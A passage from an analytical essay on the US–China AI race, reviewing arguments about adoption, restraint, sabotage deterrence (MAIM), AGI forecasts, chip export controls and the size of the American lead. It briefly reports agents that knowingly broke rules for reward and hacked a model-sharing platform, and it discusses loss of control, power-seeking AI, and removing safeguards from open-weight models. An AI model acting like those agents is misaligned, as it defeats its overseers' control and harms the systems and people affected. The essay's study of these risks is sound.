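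The chairmen compare this to Huawei. Small American phone companies kept buying Huawei equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is close to Sacks's own strategy, with China as the seller, and by his definition of winning the United States is losing some customers in its home market.

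But the dependence is weaker than in the Huawei case. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States. Beijing can't switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, far less than the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment. The chairmen's worry about later versions is more convincing. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen also warn that a model's training may affect its behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss.

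Ding's theory supports a more optimistic reading. If a free Chinese model lets Airbnb answer guests at lower cost, an American company has become more productive, and China has paid for the research. The chairmen count the same event as a loss because they care about who supplies the technology. Their remedy, a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt, would satisfy both sides.

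Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and spending figures don't help much because the models are free to download. For a wider measure, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. But OpenRouter's users are mostly developers comparing models, and they may be quicker to try a cheap foreign model than a bank or a government department.

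### Does fast progress refute the argument?

Many who argued for adoption in 2025 also expected AI to improve slowly. Horowitz and Kahn thought superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent and wrote that the best models still reasoned shallowly and lacked long-term memory. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

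AI progressed faster in 2026 than most forecasts had predicted. By January, AI was doing most of the programming at Anthropic. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Krishnan's claim that events had "effectively proven" imminent AGI wrong was premature when he made it and looks much weaker now.

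That failure does not by itself refute Ding, or Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim that effects lag behind capabilities, which could be true whether capabilities grow slowly or quickly. If models improve faster than organisations can absorb them, the lag gets longer and skill at adoption matters more. The other reply is that rivals catch up. The Asia Society paper, published in 2026, argues that AGI would be "a rapidly evolving ecosystem" that competitors could replicate, and estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. The Zhipu model supports this, because it was comparable at building exploits to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

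Zhipu's model also exposes a weakness in the argument, because a cyber exploit needs very little adoption. A small team of hackers can use one the week it gets the model, without retraining a workforce or redesigning a factory. A five-month lead could matter a great deal in a cyber conflict, even if it barely affects a country's productivity.

Capable AI might also shorten the adoption lag. Companies are slow to adopt new technology partly because they have to rewrite old software and organise messy records, and AI is now good at much of that work. None of the technologies in Ding's cases could help with their own adoption. Other delays would remain, since an AI system can't make a regulator approve a drug sooner or persuade a general to trust it.

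AI research is the hardest case for the adoption argument, because a laboratory can use its new model to help develop the next one almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals or steel mills to adopt it. If automated research speeds up progress as much as Aschenbrenner expects, the most important adoption could happen inside a handful of companies, and the gap between the best models could grow too large for wider use to offset. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages describe how a technology spreads through a society, and they are a less reliable guide to how quickly a laboratory can improve its own tools.

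## The case that short timelines call for restraint

If AI research can speed itself up, one laboratory might soon pull far ahead of the others. Aschenbrenner concluded from this that the United States should hurry. Advocates of restraint conclude from the same possibility that no country should hurry, because a frightened rival might attack the leader before it finished, or the leader might lose control of what it built.

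Most advocates of restraint don't defend their own date for when AGI will arrive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. They argue that even then, a purely self-interested government should not race. Their case is hard to dismiss as idealism because it doesn't require any government to put humanity ahead of its own country.

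### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues think a race would expose the United States to three dangers. It could lose the race, provoke a war, or win but find that no one could control its AI any longer.

The war could start by miscalculation. Nobody can measure an AI system's military value precisely, the way spies can count missiles, so two governments might each enter a crisis expecting to win. Faster weapons would leave less time to think. A nuclear power that was falling behind might let a computer decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Taiwan, already a likely flashpoint, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would make control of the island matter more to both governments.

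Earlier arms races also carried the dangers of defeat and war, but a government could believe that building faster made defeat less likely. Building AI faster makes loss of control more likely, and the winner would suffer along with everyone else. In a hypothetical example, racing raises the United States' chance of arriving first from 60 to 80 percent, but the corners both sides cut raise the chance of losing control, whoever arrives first, from 10 to 40 percent. The American chance of arriving first with a system it can control then falls from 54 to 48 percent. China's chance of doing so falls further, from 36 to 12 percent, so a president who feared Beijing more than losing control of AI might still race. Rendall and colleagues would not, because losing control could mean human extinction.

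Nobody knows how likely that is. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules to earn a reward, including the OpenAI agents that in 2026 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that a system can understand a rule and break it anyway, but not that a more capable system would seek power over people.

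Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each model before a more capable one replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value, since learning that a model is dangerous helps only if the laboratory can then stop. Advocates of racing answer that researchers learn most from the newest models and may soon have AI doing safety research for them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might help with alignment. But an obedient AI could still serve a tyrant or frighten a rival into war, and faster computers do little to speed up the laws and treaties that might prevent this.

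### How the reasons for racing turn against it

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that justify racing to superintelligence also give good reason to expect disaster from it. They write that racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and care most about their own survival. In that case, China's government would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might bomb or hack the data centres while it still could, betting that the United States would not answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons. American advocates have given China grounds for alarm. Amodei, for example, proposed a coalition that would seek military superiority and wrote of an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

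Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this and reject them all. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no one to beat. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large involves construction, electricity use and chip purchases that a rival can observe. Or China might hold back because it expected to win. That would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety, which rules out the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on.

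They dismiss too quickly the possibility that China is unaware of the stakes in AI. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to recognize them later and wanted a long head start, which is a coherent reason to race. But a head start only postpones the danger, since he admits that a rival about to fall permanently behind would be tempted to attack.

They make a similar argument about control. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so anyone who expects one country to gain a decisive advantage should also expect a sudden leap. But a sudden leap would give engineers very little time to adapt safety methods they had tried only on weaker systems, and a machine that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's army.

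### If one of the risks is small

The risk of war may well be small. Rendall and colleagues themselves suggest that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither nuclear power would lightly bomb the other over computing that seems harmless. The case for restraint would then depend on the risk of losing control of AI, and would still hold if that risk was large. If alignment instead turned out to be easy, the threat of war would remain and might even grow, since China would have more to fear from an AI that did exactly what Washington wanted.

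If both risks are small, most of the case fails. Katzke and Futerman argue that a sudden leap would make loss of control more likely, but they take no position on how likely, so the risk could still be tiny even after a large increase.

They also give an example in which a fairly large risk isn't enough to make a government hold back. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back if an agreement could cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent. Restraint therefore depends on both how dangerous superintelligence is and whether one country can influence the other.

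The cases for and against racing would both be weaker if the winner gained less than a decisive military advantage, because the United States would have less to win and China would have less reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country one step ahead in AI could dominate its rivals. It might need to be many steps ahead, and spies could steal its model before it got there.

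### Deterrence by sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Schmidt and Wang had both urged America to win the contest with China, but they and Hendrycks now argued that any country seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the plan in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say the clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. A rival would respond in stages, starting with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, a physical strike. Leading AI projects would be vulnerable because they need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and chips from fragile supply chains. Such attacks would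 themselves stop the project, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening revenge. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat would deter such projects for some years, until governments could agree on inspections.

Critics doubt that a government could detect a bid for dominance in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support earlier tripwires. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry instead that bad intelligence could lead a country to attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race would bring this danger with or without their plan. Their reply is fair, but a government that has publicly promised to act may find it harder to wait for better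 evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a weaker answer on escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks may stop working as laboratories improve their security. A country could then carry out its threat of sabotage only by firing missiles at a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But much of the security that keeps out thieves also keeps out saboteurs, so the United States could hardly follow Aschenbrenner's advice to secure its laboratories against Chinese spies while leaving them open to Chinese sabotage.

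The trigger is also hard to define. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts the plan with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is an unmistakable event, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists a clearly communicated red line among the requirements for deterrence, and concludes that the plan in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stability. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no hacker has yet taken down the national power grid. This comparison offers only limited support, because everyone notices a blackout, while a laboratory can automate its research gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when people had stopped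 making the important decisions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might delay AI progress but can't stop it permanently, since chips and algorithms would keep improving. They leave open whether deterrence is worth the danger and put more hope in cooperation.

### How talk of a race could start one

Cooperation is harder once each side believes the other is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who draw on his work, warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy even if he is right. American officials might announce a race and fund a crash programme, Chinese officials might see a rival seeking dominance and fund their own,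 and the Americans might then cite the Chinese programme as proof that they were right. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the mistrust does harm even if China never joins in, because it makes both sides less willing to work together on safety.

American talk of an AI race could plausibly push China into one, but events so far give this idea only weak support. Americans have talked this way for years, yet Rendall and colleagues still doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Beijing may discount the talk because it also watches what Washington does, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips. If so, a Manhattan Project for AGI would be far more likely to start a race than more talk of one.

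### When only one side holds back

The obvious objection to restraint is that China wins if only the United States holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They reply that no government is really in that situation, because its own choices affect what the rival does.

Much of the disagreement is about how a government ranks four outcomes. The table shows each outcome's value to one country, with higher numbers better. The column for advocates of racing is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of that view.

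| Outcome | Advocates of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Advocates of racing think a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers or Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, racing is better only if the rival races too. This is a trust dilemma, in which holding back can be the better bet even if a country isn't sure its rival will do the same. The chance that the rival holds back has to be more than one in nine with Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and more than one in three with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. The exact thresholds mean little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their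 numbers beyond their order. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The result depends on ranking mutual restraint above racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's arguments about the dangers and limited rewards of racing only make the two equal, at 3 each. Racing is then still the safer choice, because it is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. The dilemma changes only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. A president who felt sure that American engineers could control a superintelligence might never accept that last step, and neither might a confident leader in Beijing, which is why Aschenbrenner worries about a secret project.

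Verification would let each government check that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman draw on political scientists' finding that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology without exposing other secrets. They admit that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail this test. But they think a treaty on superintelligence alone could pass, because developing it would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide further checks.

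Inspectors may find it harder than expected to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies are planning for AI to take over AI research. The project might then look just like a commercial laboratory, using the same buildings and chips that serve its customers. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A near date helps because inspections would have to work only while such projects still needed giant data centres, but it also leaves governments less time to negotiate those inspections.

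The United States would give up less by holding back than the objection implies. Under Katzke and Futerman's proposal, it could keep a general technological lead over China as long as it stopped short of superintelligence. It could also take some safety measures without waiting for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues want countries to research alignment on their own and share the results, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

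Sharing of this kind would help even if China raced. But a rival in a hurry might refuse a safety method that delayed its next model by six months, and no safety method would reassure a government that mainly feared an American superintelligence working as intended.

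## How much depends on the date and on the size of the lead

How much China has to fear from an American superintelligence depends partly on how soon one could be built and how far behind China would be at the time. Forecasts of the date differ by more than 20 years. Estimates published in 2026 put the American lead at anywhere from a few weeks to nine months, and experts disagree about what the US could achieve with a lead of that size against a country with nuclear weapons.

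### Current forecasts

The slowest of the prominent forecasts come from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has an earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of when AI would take over programming at AI companies.

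| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | First "general" AI system, including robotic skills | November 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
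| Anthropic | May 2026 | "Transformative" AI | By 2028 |

The median expert on the panel thought there was an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the experts saw a 25 percent chance of it coming by 2039, so they gave it roughly a one-in-five chance overall in the next 13 years. Under their demanding definition, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that did this at ten times the cost of human labour would not count, though an intelligence agency might still pay for it.

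The Metaculus question has different criteria. According to Longterm Wiki, a system must pass a Turing test, show robotic skills and score highly on two benchmarks, and it could do all that without being able to replace a human worker. A system that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would not qualify. Metaculus users expect a "weakly general" system in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after that. Medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly, but these would put superintelligence ten months before the users' date for the first general AI.

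Kokotajlo's date rests partly on how much AI already speeds up programmers at AI companies. The AI Futures Project describes one simple method in its mid-2026 update, which moved its dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers with AI now work at twice their unaided speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that AI could replace them once the speed-up reaches twentyfold. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Starting from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, it takes 13 months. Starting from Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, a speed-up of only 4 percent, it takes almost 45 months. So people who agree about the trend can differ by more than two and a half years because they disagree about how much current tools help.

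The project's forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so the forecasts don't predict what would happen if a government imposed a slowdown.

### The forecasters' record

Recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Anthropic said in March 2025 that powerful AI could come as soon as late 2026. If that wait also turns out to be one to three times as long as expected, powerful AI would arrive between late 2026 and early 2030.

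Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but his forecast was still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

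Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent; the actual result was 40.7 percent. The survey's largest error was on a hacking benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

None of this confirms a date for AGI. FrontierMath consists of problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI developers can train a model on millions of such problems. It is much harder to check whether a manager was right to close a factory. AGI would have to do the parts of a job that are hard to test as well as the parts that benchmarks cover, and progress on one part may be weak evidence of progress on the other. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, a result that he and most other forecasters had predicted.

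Revenue is also a poor guide to AI progress, because a company can earn a great deal from AI that does only a third of a programmer's work. *AI 2027* projected that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Yet the AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed overall at only 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

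The record is still a reason to give less weight to the latest forecast dates. The expert panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. A panel that underestimates progress in the current year is probably also too late when it forecasts 2050, but nobody can tell from such misses whether the right date is 2045 or 2030.

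### An illustration: cutting off China's chips

The date matters a great deal for export controls. In an illustration with invented numbers, the United States stops all sales of advanced chips to China today, and Chinese factories take seven years to reach the point where they make as many chips a year as Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. During those seven years, China's stock of AI computing power would have doubled every year with American chips. Without them it grows by 25 percent a year, from smuggling and early domestic production.

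| AGI arrives in | China's stock without the ban | China's stock with the ban | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 times today's | 1.6 times today's | 39% |
| 6 years | 64 times today's | 3.8 times today's | 6% |
| 15 years | 32,768 times today's | 32,645 times today's | Over 99% |

If AGI arrives in two years, China's computing power is 16 months behind where it would otherwise have been. That is a useful American lead, though Chinese laboratories could make up some of it with better algorithms. Denial works best if AGI arrives in six years, when China is four years behind in computing power and has almost no time left to build its own supply. By year 15 the advantage is gone. In practice, no country could double its computing power 15 times in a row, and the lost years would have a larger effect if growth were slower, but the relative gap would still shrink every year after the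 seventh.

The ban may also speed up China's efforts to replace American chips, depending on what China would have done without it. Suppose Chinese companies would take seven years to replace American chips under the ban, but twelve if they could still buy from Nvidia. The ban then brings a Chinese chip industry forward by five years. If AGI arrives in year six, China has not yet replaced American chips, and the United States has its lead. If AGI arrives in year 15, the United States has mainly helped to create a competitor, and has given up the chance to impose a ban later, when it would have mattered. But if Beijing is determined to replace American chips as fast as it can, and would need seven years with or without the ban, the ban speeds up nothing. Much of the dispute over chip controls is about which of these assumptions about China is closer to the truth.

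Governments have to choose without knowing the date. The Metaculus forecast gives better than even odds that AGI will arrive within the seven years, while the expert panel puts the odds below one in five. On these assumptions, someone who trusts Metaculus has a good case for a ban, while someone who trusts the panel needs some other reason for one, such as keeping chips out of Chinese weapons.

### Policies that make sense at any date

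Some measures don't depend on who is right. Several of those below draw on Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

- Guard AI laboratories against theft. This protects a short lead if AGI is near and valuable trade secrets if it isn't.
- Disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks more strictly, and give armed forces backup communications. Ordinary hackers are reason enough to do this now.
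- Get better at detecting new diseases and making vaccines quickly. AI may help terrorists design pathogens, and epidemics also happen without anyone's help.
- Start research on how inspectors could verify limits on AI. Miles Brundage points out that past arms control agreements needed years of basic research and negotiation.
- Train officials to test AI models and to use them well.
- Keep a channel open between Washington and Beijing for AI accidents, which are possible with the systems that already exist.

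These measures cost little compared with a crash programme, but a government that took all of them would still face the hardest question, which is whether to race.

### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index. Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match American ones on that index, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

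Other measures suggest that the gap has narrowed a good deal. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalls that in late 2022 some experts put the American lead at three years or more. DeepSeek's R1 model cut it to months in early 2025, and new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba seemed to cut it to weeks in July 2026. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, as the article discloses. But two days later, the same newspaper published *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, in which Shen (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model scored 32.2 percent in American and British tests of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

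Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It was still 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability on three simulated computer networks and found it about equal to that of a model Anthropic had released four months earlier (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, AISI, 2026).

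The smallest estimate of the lead comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Small differences in scores can be misleading when models are close to the top of a test. A model that scores 98 percent makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96, which could decide whether it completes a long task where any mistake means failure.

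A lag of four to seven months fits most of this evidence. The Asia Society's estimate is lower, at two or three months, and David Sacks's is higher, at six to nine. But outsiders can measure only the models they can access. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American laboratories keep their best models in-house for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the real lead is larger than the measured one.

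### What shrinks a lead and what might widen it

Followers can catch up without repeating all of the leader's work. They can learn from a published paper which method worked and skip the experiments that failed. If the leader sells access to its model, rivals can train their own models on its answers. Theft is quicker still, because a thief who copies the finished model needs only enough chips to run it. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI could keep out even today's AI agents, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

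Companies also give models away. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. AISI points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so these releases help everyone else catch up with both countries more than they help China catch up with the United States. Within a few months of developing a dangerous capability, a country may have more than one rival to worry about.

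Most of these routes depend on the leader publishing its research or selling access to its best model. A laboratory that did neither would leave its rivals with only theft and their own research. Companies have to release models to earn money, so they rarely stay this closed for long. A government project might, and so might a company whose model was worth more for doing research than as a product.

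Automated research could then turn the same lag in time into a much larger gap between the two countries' models. Suppose China stays seven months behind and AI makes American research ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expects. By the time Chinese laboratories have the same automated researchers, American laboratories will have made progress that would have taken 70 months, or almost six years, at the old pace.

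American companies also have many more chips to run and test automated researchers. EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on advanced computing could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Chips would also limit the leader, because a better training method helps only once someone has used it to train a model, which takes time on many chips. When the AI Futures Project added this training step to its forecasting model, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

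### Whether a lead could be decisive

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and James Fearon argues that this difference is decisive in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in a RAND collection. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, as it had to do before 1945. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population, a minuscule economy and thousands fewer warheads, but it can deter an invasion because it might destroy an American or South Korean city in response. Fearon sees no reason why an AI that made America even richer, or its drones much better, would overcome China's deterrent.

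To dominate a nuclear rival, a country would need to destroy nearly all its weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. A first strike has to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. It also couldn't be sure of the 99 percent, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. The defender can add decoys, or move its launchers at random so that no intelligence could predict where they will be. A cyberattack on command systems might paralyse them, but only for a while.

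A perfect missile shield faces similar problems, and a rival could go around it. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that countries could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory, as traffickers do with drugs. He allows that an AI able to control people's minds could defeat all this, but he compares such arguments to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If an AI could do anything physics allows, he writes, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

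The best reply to Fearon is that defenders need time to respond. A country can disconnect a computer system quickly, but it needs years to build a new submarine. If AI improved a great deal in a few months, a rival's forces could be vulnerable before its countermeasures were ready. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a time. But he doubts that any leader would risk the country's cities on an untested plan, and he points out that the attacker would also need time to build the weapons an AI designs and train soldiers to use them. I would not expect a lead of seven months to be enough, though a lead of several years might be.

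Another reply is that leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a government might attack a rival's AI project out of fear of a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible. Rendall and colleagues agree that unfounded fears could make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis. The race could therefore be dangerous even if winning it brought no decisive advantage, but that danger is not evidence that the winner would dominate.

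Brundage and Sarah Kreps disagree about whether speed makes this danger worse. Kreps thinks governments are most likely to miscalculate in the long period before AGI, when nobody knows what a rival has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies that competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a country that hopes to win a military advantage has a strong reason to hide its progress.

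Fearon's argument is also narrower than it first seems, because it mainly concerns whether one nuclear power could conquer or coerce another over its vital interests. He grants that better targeting and hacking could help a country win a limited war over territory that matters less to its opponent, and mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons might keep Beijing and Washington safe from invasion without settling who controls the island. He takes no position on an AI that pursues its own aims, against which a nuclear arsenal might offer no protection.

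## Whether China is racing to AGI

The case for racing also assumes that China is trying to reach AGI first. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI* carefully examined that assumption in April 2025 through an imagined debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The newsletter gave the Skeptic the stronger case, finding no clear evidence that senior Chinese officials expected AGI within years, no central project to build it, and an enormous funding gap between Chinese and American laboratories. Since then, Chinese models have improved a great deal, and the Communist Party's theoretical journal has warned of an intelligence explosion. The Skeptic's account of what the government is doing has held up well, but the account of what Chinese companies want and what people close to power believe needs revising.

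### Plans built around adoption

China's most comprehensive AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which Premier Li Qiang introduced in March 2024. The State Council added targets in August 2025. According to Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition*, the targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for the whole country to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035. Transformer notes that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. A provincial official could make substantial progress towards these targets with existing models.

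According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a full chapter on computing power. On AGI, though, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this wording as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any approach.

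Some of the confusion about China's aims comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* is the "universal" in "universal charger", so the phrase can mean either a machine that matches people at everything or a chatbot that writes both letters and code. When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, first used the term in spring 2023, an American reader could easily have seen a commitment to AGI. A couple of months later, ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes, an opinion article in the People's Daily explained the term by contrasting it with AI built for a single task. The industry ministry then invited proposals for "AGI" data centres with just 1,024 chips, and put AGI in the same funding round as the metaverse.

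The translation point explains less now than it did in 2023. The AI scientist Zeng Yi told China Daily in February 2026 that AGI is an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human-level intelligence, which is close to the American meaning. He distinguished it from superintelligence, which he thought would be harder for people to understand and control. In November, Fan (2026), a researcher at an industry ministry centre, asked in a Party newspaper article, *What Kind of Artificial General Intelligence Do We Need*, whether society needs AGI at all. He concluded that it does, provided people can trace what the system did and correct its mistakes. He compared AGI to steam engines and electricity, which changed society once people had built institutions to manage them. Chinese writers know what Americans mean by AGI, but they seldom describe its arrival as a finish line.

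Chinese regulators have also been willing to make companies wait. Baidu had a demonstration version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, but it had to wait months to release it to the general public, until the government had finished its rules on generative AI and granted a licence. The government would probably have moved faster if it had thought a few months could be decisive.

### Money and chips

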